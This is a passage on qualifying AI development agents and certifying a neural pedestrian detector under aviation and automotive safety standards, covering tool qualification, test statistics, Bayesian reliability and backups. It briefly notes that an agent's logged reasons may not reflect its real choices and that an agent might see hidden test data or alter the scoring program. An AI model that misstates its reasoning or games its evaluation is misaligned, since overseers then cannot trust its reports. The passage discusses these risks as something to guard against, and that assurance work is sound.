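EASA's objective LM-03 has the applicant document the credit it seeks from the training environment and qualify the environment accordingly. Issue 02 of the concept paper gives no means of compliance for this objective. The qualification needed depends largely on what the applicant takes credit for. An applicant that reports the score printed by the training software takes credit from that software, but it needs no such credit if the custodian recalculates the score with a separate program. The training curves that LM-05 calls for come only from the environment, so the applicant needs credit from the environment for them.

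LM-02 describes the environment as hardware and software. An agent that changes settings during training or decides when to stop it is reasonably part of that environment. Once the team has frozen the pipeline and retrained without the agent, the environment consists only of the scripts, the training software and the machines, which are much easier to qualify. EASA accepts a similar argument in IMP-07, where the applicant normally has to compare the training platform with the one used for verification, but not if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target computer.

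### What the newer standards add

Standards bodies are drafting rules for AI tools. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope of ISO/IEC TS 22440 includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", which would cover a development agent. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from a June 2026 workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft of TS 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix may change before publication, so a team can't yet base its case on it.

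For road vehicles, ISO (2024) has published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI that applies ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. Validas, a company that works on tool qualification, takes the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800 and turns each into a class of errors that a tool might make. For an agent that labels the detector's images, the list could start like this:

- Accuracy: the agent marks the wrong edge of a person.
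- Integrity: it overwrites a corrected label with an old one.
- Representativeness: it discards images that it finds hard to label, most of them taken at dusk.
- Traceability: it saves labels without recording which video they came from.

The team can then rate how likely it is to detect each error, as in the table above. This is more useful than rating the agent as a whole, because an automatic check can find missing video references, but only a person or a trusted second source can find a wrongly marked edge.

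In aviation, the obvious place for such rules is the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983. It is still a draft, so for now applicants can rely only on DO-330, LM-03 and discussions with their certification authority.

### Why agents resist qualification

In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) doubts that an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement. Charrier works for Wind River, which makes operating systems for embedded computers. His main reason is that AI results are probabilistic approximations, while qualified tools are expected to be predictable. He concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard is updated.

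#### Incomplete requirements

According to Pothon, DO-330 distinguishes two kinds of requirement. Operational requirements describe what the user needs the tool to do and may leave out its other functions. Tool requirements, which apply from TQL-4 upwards, have to describe every function and feature. They should also identify how the tool can fail and how it responds to those failures, so that it doesn't produce wrong output.

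Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, because it will attempt almost any task a user can describe. Stricter levels add analysis of how much of the tool's own code its tests have covered. The core of the agent is a neural network, so this analysis has the same weakness as it has for the detector. TQL-5 avoids most of these problems because operational requirements are enough, so the agent's verification jobs are much easier to qualify than its design jobs.

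#### Varying output

A compiler normally gives the same output for the same code, so one successful test remains valid. An agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so the team can only estimate how often it fails, which takes many trials. If the agent makes no serious error in 299 representative tasks, the team can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the team needs 2,995 tasks without a serious error.

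This makes qualification expensive but doesn't rule it out. The aim of DO-330 is to ensure that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process, and in many tasks people make serious errors more than 0.1% of the time. Charrier questions whether anyone can estimate the number of false positives and false negatives. A team can estimate them for a narrow task with known answers, but not for a 60-day project.

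#### Frequent updates

When a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA expects an analysis of the change's impact. The provider of a hosted model can change it without telling anyone, in which case the team cannot do this analysis. Even when the provider announces each new version, the team has to repeat the trials. At half an hour of expert checking per task, 299 tasks take about 150 hours, so a new version every two months would require about 900 hours a year. Keeping the old version and recording its exact settings avoids repeat trials until the provider retires that version.

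#### Whether an agent is a tool at all

New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority (2025) describes four roles for AI in aviation work. A "tool" carries out specific commands while the person keeps full responsibility for the thinking. An "assistant" offers suggestions, a "collaborator" produces analysis that people rely on, and a "role redefiner" makes or carries out decisions autonomously while a person oversees it. Qualification was designed for the "tool" role, but an agent that spends 60 days building the detector is closer to a "role redefiner".

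There is therefore a persuasive case for counting the agent as a developer when people can completely verify what it produces, such as the training code. Engineers also work without complete requirements, vary in their work and change jobs, yet nobody qualifies them as tools. Under the standards, other people verify their work. But people can't completely verify the trained network, so part of the confidence in it comes from the engineers' training, experience and accountability. There is no agreed way to establish the same things for an agent.

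### Options that remain

#### Qualify one narrow use

The team could qualify an AI model for a single verification job, such as flagging images whose labels may be wrong. One operational requirement might be that it flags at least 95% of the images that show a person but are labelled as an empty crossing. The team would keep a fixed version of the model on its own servers and restrict its output to a list of image numbers.

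If it flags 970 of 1,000 such images in a trial, the 95% lower confidence limit on its true detection rate is about 96%. That meets the requirement if the trial images resemble the labelling mistakes that occur in the project. Under DO-178C, this would be a criterion 3 tool at TQL-5, with credit for this check only.

Pothon describes a precedent in which an applicant who lacks the documents for TQL-4 may still qualify a tool at TQL-5, provided the applicant limits the claim to the data that the tool directly checks. It is less certain that an authority would accept a statistical trial of a language model, and Charrier's position suggests that some specialists would object.

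#### Qualify the checker

Often a small ordinary program can check the agent's work. For example, the agent may divide the detector's images into development and test data by any method if a 100-line program then confirms that no crossing appears in both. The program has few functions, gives the same answer every time and rarely needs an update. At level C, the agent would need TQL-3 to divide the data unchecked, while the program needs only TQL-5. The custodian's scoring program and a proof checker work in the same way.

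An agent may write the checker, because DO-330 doesn't require developers to qualify the tools they use to build a TQL-5 tool. The team still has to verify the checker against its operational requirements, using expected results from a source outside the agent's model family.

This option covers only properties that a program can check, such as whether two folders share any crossings. A program can't confirm that a list of hazards is complete or that a label is right. If the applicant cites the checker as a reason to drop other verification, criterion 2 applies and raises the level to TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

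#### Claim no credit

The team can treat everything the agent produces as a draft and verify it as if a new colleague had written it. Di Miscio and Saracino advise companies to start more cautiously, by having AI review people's work before letting it create any. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* goes much further and proposes AI tools for every stage of software development under ISO 26262, with minimal human intervention. The paper describes this concept as mainly theoretical.

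Claiming no credit takes less work than it may seem. For the detector, reading the frozen pipeline takes about 20 hours and checking the test labels about 42, a small fraction of the 60 working days an engineer might have spent on development. The team also has to record which files came from the agent and who has reviewed each one. LHP reports that assessors of car software now ask who or what generated an item and what evidence supports it.

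For the detector, the options work best together. Small checkers can cover the data split, the scores and any proofs, and people can verify the training code and the test labels, so the team claims no credit for the agent on any of these. People can also check a sample of the training labels and approve the architecture search space beforehand, but neither step verifies the resulting network. If the team claims no credit for the agent's judgement on the labels and architecture either, its case for the network depends on evidence about the trained model itself.

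## Replacing evidence about the process with evidence about the trained model

Suppose an assessor receives the finished pedestrian detector with a score of 0.941 on 15,000 hidden images, a frozen pipeline and a log of 2,400 entries that nobody has read in full. The custodian documented the tests well, but there is little record of why the detector was built the way it was. The assessor has to decide how much of the missing process evidence the test results can replace. Engineers debated the same question about ordinary software long before AI agents existed, and much of what they worked out applies to trained networks.

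### The case for judging the product

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that the process evidence a standard requires is often the only support for a claim that critical software will rarely fail. They find no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions achieves a given failure rate.

Counting the faults that a process prevents doesn't show how much it improves reliability, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A process that removed only those faults would look effective by this count but would hardly change the software's reliability.

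Experiments are unlikely to show how well a development standard works. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that safety-critical software should have no faults by the time of its final checks and no failures in operation, so researchers can't judge a standard by how far it reduces faults or failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

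This argument is stronger when agents do the development, because engineers have little experience of which practices prevent faults in agents' work, and the reasons an agent writes down may have had no effect on its choices. A score on properly hidden images avoids both problems.

An FAA-sponsored attempt to base approval on results produced the Overarching Properties. They set three conditions for a finished system instead of listing activities. *Intent* requires the defined behaviour to match what people want the system to do. *Correctness* requires the system to behave as defined in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* requires that anything in the system that the defined behaviour doesn't need has no unacceptable effect. An applicant may use any convincing argument that the system meets each condition.

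For the detector, evidence of intent would have to come from people who know the crossing, and the hidden images would provide much of the evidence of correctness. Innocuity is the hardest to show. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can look for code that no requirement explains, but nobody can sort a network's weights that way. The applicant would have to argue from tests, or put something around the network that limits the harm it can do.

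### The case for keeping process evidence

Littlewood and Strigini stress that software reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to calculate it for one environment from tests in another. A detector tested in Spain may do worse in a Norwegian winter. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, a claim that software has no faults carries over to any new use with the same range of inputs and required responses, even if some inputs become more common. Evidence that software has no faults comes mostly from the development process.

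Product evidence also depends on the testing process. The score of 0.941 is useful evidence only if the images represent the crossings, the labels are right, and the agent could neither see the images nor change the scoring program. An assessor can therefore accept a sparse record of how the agent chose the network much more easily than a sparse record of how the custodian tested it.

The strongest reason to keep process evidence is the number of tests that rare failures require.

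### How much testing can show

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still consistent with such a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 and

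*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim of no more than 1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

For the detector, the sensible trial is one approach to a crossing with a person on it, and a failure is not finding the person in time for the car to stop. If the 15,000 hidden images are video frames of 790 people and the detector finds every person in time, the limit is 3/790, or about one missed person in 260. A car that meets ten people a day on crossings could then miss one every 26 days. A claim of one miss in a million approaches would require three million approaches without a miss. A hundred test cars that each meet ten people a day would need more than eight years to make that many.

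The most demanding requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this isn't absurd. A system that fails at that rate has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But under the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft. The whole fleet flies only about 100 million hours in those 30 years, so even a perfect record would supply a thirtieth of the hours needed.

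Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion with a different calculation. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers who run 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

#### Ways around the numbers

A team could repair each fault that testing finds and predict the repaired version's reliability from the trend in failures. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program and found that a team would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted failure rate became acceptable, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system, where the mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold while the total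 test time rose 11.7-fold.

Retraining makes this worse for a network. A programmer who repairs one line of code hopes to leave the rest of the program unchanged, but two training runs can produce networks that disagree on thousands of images. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an ordinary repair can do unlimited damage, and that only a long run without failures gives confidence in the repair. Littlewood and Wright study how many failure-free tests a team should require after a failure. For a retrained detector, the cautious choice is to restart the count from zero.

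Testing on fast computers is more promising, but the images would have to come from a simulator. Three billion hours at ten frames a second is about 10¹⁴ images, which a thousand processors could get through in about four months if each handled 10,000 images a second. The result would be a failure rate on simulated roads, with no evidence about scenes the simulator leaves out. Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the software.

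They do find that testing is feasible when a system rarely receives an input and engineers can test each input quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, showing the one-in-a-billion figure would take over a million years for a system that acts ten times a second, but 16 days for one that acts once a month. Emergency systems can come close to the second case, which matters for the design of backups.

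### Process evidence as a starting belief

Testing rules out faults that show up often, but not rare ones. Process evidence can make it less likely that there are any faults. Strigini and Povyakalo combine the two with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief.

Let *t* be the assessor's confidence, before any testing, that the component is fault-free. This confidence comes from process evidence such as reviews, proofs and a record of good products from the same process. A fault here means something that makes the system violate a safety requirement, so harmless quirks don't count. With probability 1 − *t*, the component has faults and fails with some unknown probability *p* on each demand, meaning each occasion when it has to work.

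After *n* demands without a failure, a faulty component would have survived with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and a fault-free one with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the component is faulty is now

(1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

It fails on the next demand only if it is faulty, and then with probability *p*, so the expected failure probability is

*p*(1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

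Nobody knows *p*, so the assessor takes the value that gives the worst result. The table shows the calculation for *t* = 0.9 and *n* = 10,000.

| If faulty, the component fails on one demand in | Chance that it is faulty, after the tests | Expected failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.9 |
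| 1,000,000 | 9.9% | 0.1 |

Testing would almost certainly have revealed a fault that causes frequent failures, while one that very rarely causes a failure could still be there but does little harm. The worst case is a fault in between, which causes a failure about once in as many demands as the team tested.

The maximum has a neat form. Write *x* for *np* and replace (1 − *p*)ⁿ by e^(−*x*). Setting the derivative to zero then gives

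(*x* − 1)e^(*x*−1) = (1 − *t*)/(e*t*)

and the worst-case expected failure probability is (*x* − 1)/*n*. For *t* = 0.9, *x* is 1.039 and the result is about 4 in a million. For *t* = 0.5, *x* is 1.278 and the result is about 28 in a million.

| Confidence *t* before testing | Worst case after 10,000 failure-free demands | Failure-free demands needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4 in a million | 3,700 |
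| 0.9 | 4 in a million | 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 28 in a million | 280,000 |
| 0.1 | 110 in a million | 1.1 million |

The last column converts process evidence into testing time. The hundred test cars collect 1,000 approaches a day, so if *t* drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the test takes about 280 days instead of 39.

If *t* is zero, the method gives no useful limit. An assessor who was certain of a particular failure probability would still be certain of it after any number of successes. Someone who starts with no process evidence can avoid this by assuming that every value of *p* is equally likely beforehand. That assumption gives about 100 in a million after 10,000 clean demands, but nobody has evidence for it.

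#### Limits of the method

Strigini and Povyakalo give an example of why confidence in the development process isn't enough alone. Nobody would accept a 90% chance that avionics software has no catastrophic faults if the other 10% could mean a failure on one flight in 100, even though that chance might seem to satisfy the rule that such failures should not occur in the life of an aircraft type. A thousand flights without a failure practically rule out such a high failure rate, so evidence about the process works better combined with evidence from operation.

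They also warn that a prior that looks pessimistic can give an optimistic answer. If the assessor assumes that a faulty component would fail on nearly every demand, a few successes seem to prove that the component is fault-free. The worst-case *p* also depends on how many future demands the assessor is considering, so the worst value for the next demand isn't the worst for the next 10,000.

Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extends the approach by calculating worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that an assessor need not assume independent tests, which would help when the test video shows the same few crossings. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based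 Systems* notes that these methods can give overly conservative results and proposes remedies.

A harder problem is that the detector is wrong on about 6% of frames, so nobody can call it fault-free. A claim of fault-freeness can only cover the whole approach to the crossing, where 19 frames and the rest of the car make up for many errors. Even there, it is more honest to claim a failure probability below some tiny value than a probability of zero. Strigini and Povyakalo allow for this "quasi-fault-freeness". A bound of one in a million adds about one in a million to the results in the table.

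#### Where *t* comes from when an agent did the work

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for *t*. The first is a series of similar products that came from the same process and have run for a long time without trouble. An agent that its provider updates every two months won't have such a record, and it isn't clear that two versions of the agent count as the same process.

The second source is an estimate of how many faults development introduces and how many verification catches. It suits agents better because a team can measure both on tasks with known faults. Suppose, as an invented example, that development leaves an average of two dangerous faults and a good verifier misses 10% of them. An average of 0.2 faults then remain, and if faults arise independently, the chance *t* that none remains is e^(−0.2), or 0.82. A verifier from the developer's own model family might miss 46%, as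 in the earlier example of shared misconceptions. An average of 0.92 faults would then remain, and *t* would fall to 0.40. For a worst case of one in a million, the team with the good verifier needs about 76,000 clean approaches and the team with the weaker one needs about 380,000. The hundred cars would take 76 days to complete the smaller number and more than a year to complete the larger.

Assessors shouldn't simply pick a number for *t*. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, and that experts in critical software rarely get any. An assessor who has never seen how agent-built components perform over ten years has even less basis for an estimate, so a value of 0.9 would be hard to defend.

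### What each kind of product evidence has shown

#### Scenario tests and field trials

Tests with representative images or scenes are the most direct evidence about the trained model, and the 3/*n* rule limits how low a failure rate they can demonstrate. EASA's *MLEAP* (2024) compares them with other methods. Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project for EASA, and their findings don't bind the agency.

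| Question about the model | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical tests | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training give stable results? | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Is the trained model stable? | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| How does it handle rare, difficult cases? | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistics |
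| Can the system reach a dangerous state? | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Does the method scale? | Needs people | Through sampling | Only locally |

The consortium made these judgements partly in advance, so they can guide planning but are not measurements. It suggests that teams may consider field trials and expert judgement for low-criticality applications.

MLEAP also found a large gap between laboratory metrics and what the industrial task requires. The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes three test cases, including a system that transcribes air traffic control instructions, with a target of 10% wrong words, and one that finds damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. An inspector would want to know which 5% of the damage the second system gets wrong, just as the detector's assessor should ask about the 7% of errors that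 its requirement allows. The system may be usable if the errors are on scratches in the paint, but not if they are on lightning strikes.

#### Generalisation bounds

The generalisation bound EASA gives for objective LM-04 is far too loose to be useful for the detector. MLEAP tried several kinds of bound on a small practice problem and on the aviation cases. For moderately sized networks, the bounds were precise enough to add confidence that test performance would persist, but for deep networks they were inconclusive. Networks that scored better on some measures based on the size of the weights even tended to do worse on new data.

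Bounds may help for systems like the third test case, the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, because its network takes only a few numbers as input and reproduces existing tables. The detector's team will probably have to rely on the bounds from hidden test images, which have the same limits as any other test.

#### Robustness proofs

MLEAP reports that most stability and robustness properties that tools can verify are local, meaning they cover inputs close to a particular example. Global proofs are possible in some cases with few inputs. Solvers turn the network's arithmetic into constraints and can give exact answers. Abstract interpretation calculates approximate limits on the output, which is less precise but works on larger networks.

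Proofs avoid the 3/*n* problem within the region they cover. But 15,000 local proofs would cover 15,000 small regions, and an input showing a new person on a new crossing would probably fall outside all of them.

Another method, reachability analysis, combines the network with a model of the vehicle and calculates which states the whole system can reach. This is the most important question for safety, but the answer depends on the vehicle model, and so far the method suits systems with few inputs better than systems that use cameras.

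#### Interpretability

Interpretability tools are meant to show which parts of the input or network led to an output. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance lists heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the result, as one possible technique. A heat map could show that a detector is reacting to the white stripes instead of the person, and the team could then add images of people on unmarked roads.

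Finding a flaw this way is useful, but sensible heat maps on 100 images don't give a failure rate. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) note that "explainability" and "interpretability" have different and sometimes conflicting meanings, so a team that cites such evidence has to define what it shows. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, was produced by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when the applicant can't fully explain a model's internal logic. For the detector, interpretability is better used to find test cases than to justify dropping them.

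#### Monitoring in service

Operation supplies more evidence than any test. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a safety-critical system in a car model with *t* = 0.5. After the fleet has run for a year without a failure, the worst-case probability that it runs for another year without one is above 80%, or above 95% if *t* = 0.9. For predictions further into the future, the worst-case probability falls towards *t*.

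This evidence comes after the risk has begun. A manufacturer can avoid part of the risk by running the detector in cars that people drive, recording its outputs without connecting them to the brakes. The detector can't report people it didn't see, so the manufacturer needs another way to find misses, such as comparing the detector's outputs with the driver's braking. If the driver and the detector both overlook a cyclist who swerves in time, the miss will be logged as a success.

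*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) found that practical advice for the operational phase remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. It describes drift monitoring, which checks whether inputs or outputs in service have shifted from those in training. For the detector, this could reveal that many more children are using one crossing after a new housing estate opens, before any of them is hurt.

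### Lowering what the model must prove

All five kinds of evidence are too weak to show that a deep network will almost never fail. A team can instead design the system so that the network doesn't have to be that reliable.

#### Monitors and limits

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the network or its inputs while the system is running. One kind detects inputs unlike those the network was designed for, and Cima and colleagues consider it a prerequisite for any performance guarantee. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also distinguishes a model's intended behaviour inside its design domain from its unintended behaviour outside it.

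Monitors also raise false alarms. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary frames will raise one every ten seconds on average. The team can require several flagged frames in a row, but that delays the response to a real problem. A monitor can also classify an image as ordinary when the detector gets it wrong, and if the same agent wrote both, the same mistake about which conditions matter may affect both.

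Limits on what the system may do can be enforced without interpreting the image. Suppose the car's map contains the crossings and a simple program keeps the speed to 30 km/h near them. With the same reaction time and braking, the car stops in 10 metres instead of 23. The detector now has 48 frames instead of 19, and it can detect the person from much closer and still leave room to stop, when an adult is about 170 pixels tall instead of 74. People whom the detector confuses with the background at a distance are a smaller problem at that size. The drawbacks are that the car is slower and that the limit does not protect people who cross elsewhere.

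#### Conventional backups

A backup that uses no machine learning, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking, can detect people the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one person in 250 and the radar misses one in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person in one case out of 250,000.

Butler and Finelli show why a team can't assume that failures are independent. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate is once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then conclude that the versions are independent will overstate the system's reliability more than 300-fold. Radar and camera have less in common than two programs with the same specification, but both might still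 miss a child crouching behind a parked car.

The chance that the detector and the radar both miss someone is the detector's miss rate multiplied by the radar's miss rate *among the people the detector missed*. To show that the radar finds 99% of those people, the team needs 299 of them without a radar miss. If the detector misses one person in 250, collecting those cases takes about 75,000 approaches and shows a joint miss rate of one in 25,000. Testing the pair directly to that rate takes the same number of approaches by the 3/*n* rule. The radar therefore saves no testing unless engineers have a physical reason, such as that radar doesn't depend on light, to expect it to miss different people.

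One argument for a backup doesn't require its failures to be independent of the network's. The number of people both devices miss can't exceed the number either misses alone, so if the radar brake alone meets the requirement for missed pedestrians, engineers don't have to prove anything about the network's misses. The old methods work again for the radar's short braking program. It receives demands rarely, so engineers can test many quickly. It is also simple enough that one might credibly claim it has no faults, which Strigini and Povyakalo think possible mainly for inherently simple products. With *t* = 0.9 and 10,000 clean demands, its worst-case probability of failure per demand is 4 in a million. The radar's hardware and its view of the road need separate evidence.

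Any backup is easier to assess if the whole design stays simple. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyse a life-critical system's reliability accurately only if few components interact and their interactions during failures are simple. A system to which the agent has added six interdependent monitors would be harder to assess than one with a radar and a speed limit. The backup must also rarely brake needlessly.

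A backup doesn't automatically reduce the assurance the network needs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires a machine-learning component to meet the full rigour of its assigned level even when it is part of a larger system. Any benefit from the backup has to come earlier, in the safety assessment, when the severity of the network's failure is judged with the backup in place.

### The assurance levels at which this works

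Aviation regulators usually associate levels A to D with aircraft system failure conditions that should occur less than once in 10⁹, 10⁷, 10⁵ and 10³ flight hours. These limits serve as a benchmark here, but regulators don't require anyone to demonstrate them for software faults, so the table shows only how much tests alone could establish.

| Level | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 units running day and night |
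|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |

At level D, evidence about the trained model can make up for nearly all the reasons missing from an agent's log. The assessor still needs the requirements that people validated, a record of who held the test data, and the frozen pipeline, because without these she can't tell what the tests measured. For an advisory function like the cruising-altitude network from Collins, which leaves the decision to the pilot, a small project can obtain a few thousand representative hours.

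Level C is workable with more requirements. The team would have to collect the 300,000 hours in representative conditions with no dangerous failure, and start again after each retraining. It could shorten the test by measuring *t* in trials on known faults. It would also need a monitor for conditions outside the design domain. A person should have reviewed the data rules in the pipeline, since rare conditions missing from both the training and the test images could otherwise go unnoticed.

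At level B, 100 units would have to run for 34 years. Process evidence could in principle close part of that gap, but nobody has the record of agent-built components needed to justify a high *t*. At level A the gap is 100 times larger. At both levels, the practical course is to keep the network out of the critical role and have a conventional component meet the requirement. This agrees with EASA's initial refusal to accept machine learning at levels A and B, although the agency's concern is that assurance techniques in general are immature, not that agents are involved.

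The same reasoning applies to cars, although they have no equivalent table for a learned detector. If the car's speed is limited at crossings and a radar brake meets the requirement for missed pedestrians on its own, the assessor can accept the agent's thin log and ask mainly for the custodian's records, the scores for each group of pedestrians and the rate of needless braking. If the detector is the only thing that can stop the car, a test in which it found all 790 people is far too small, and no test that the manufacturer could finish before launch would make up for the missing reasons.
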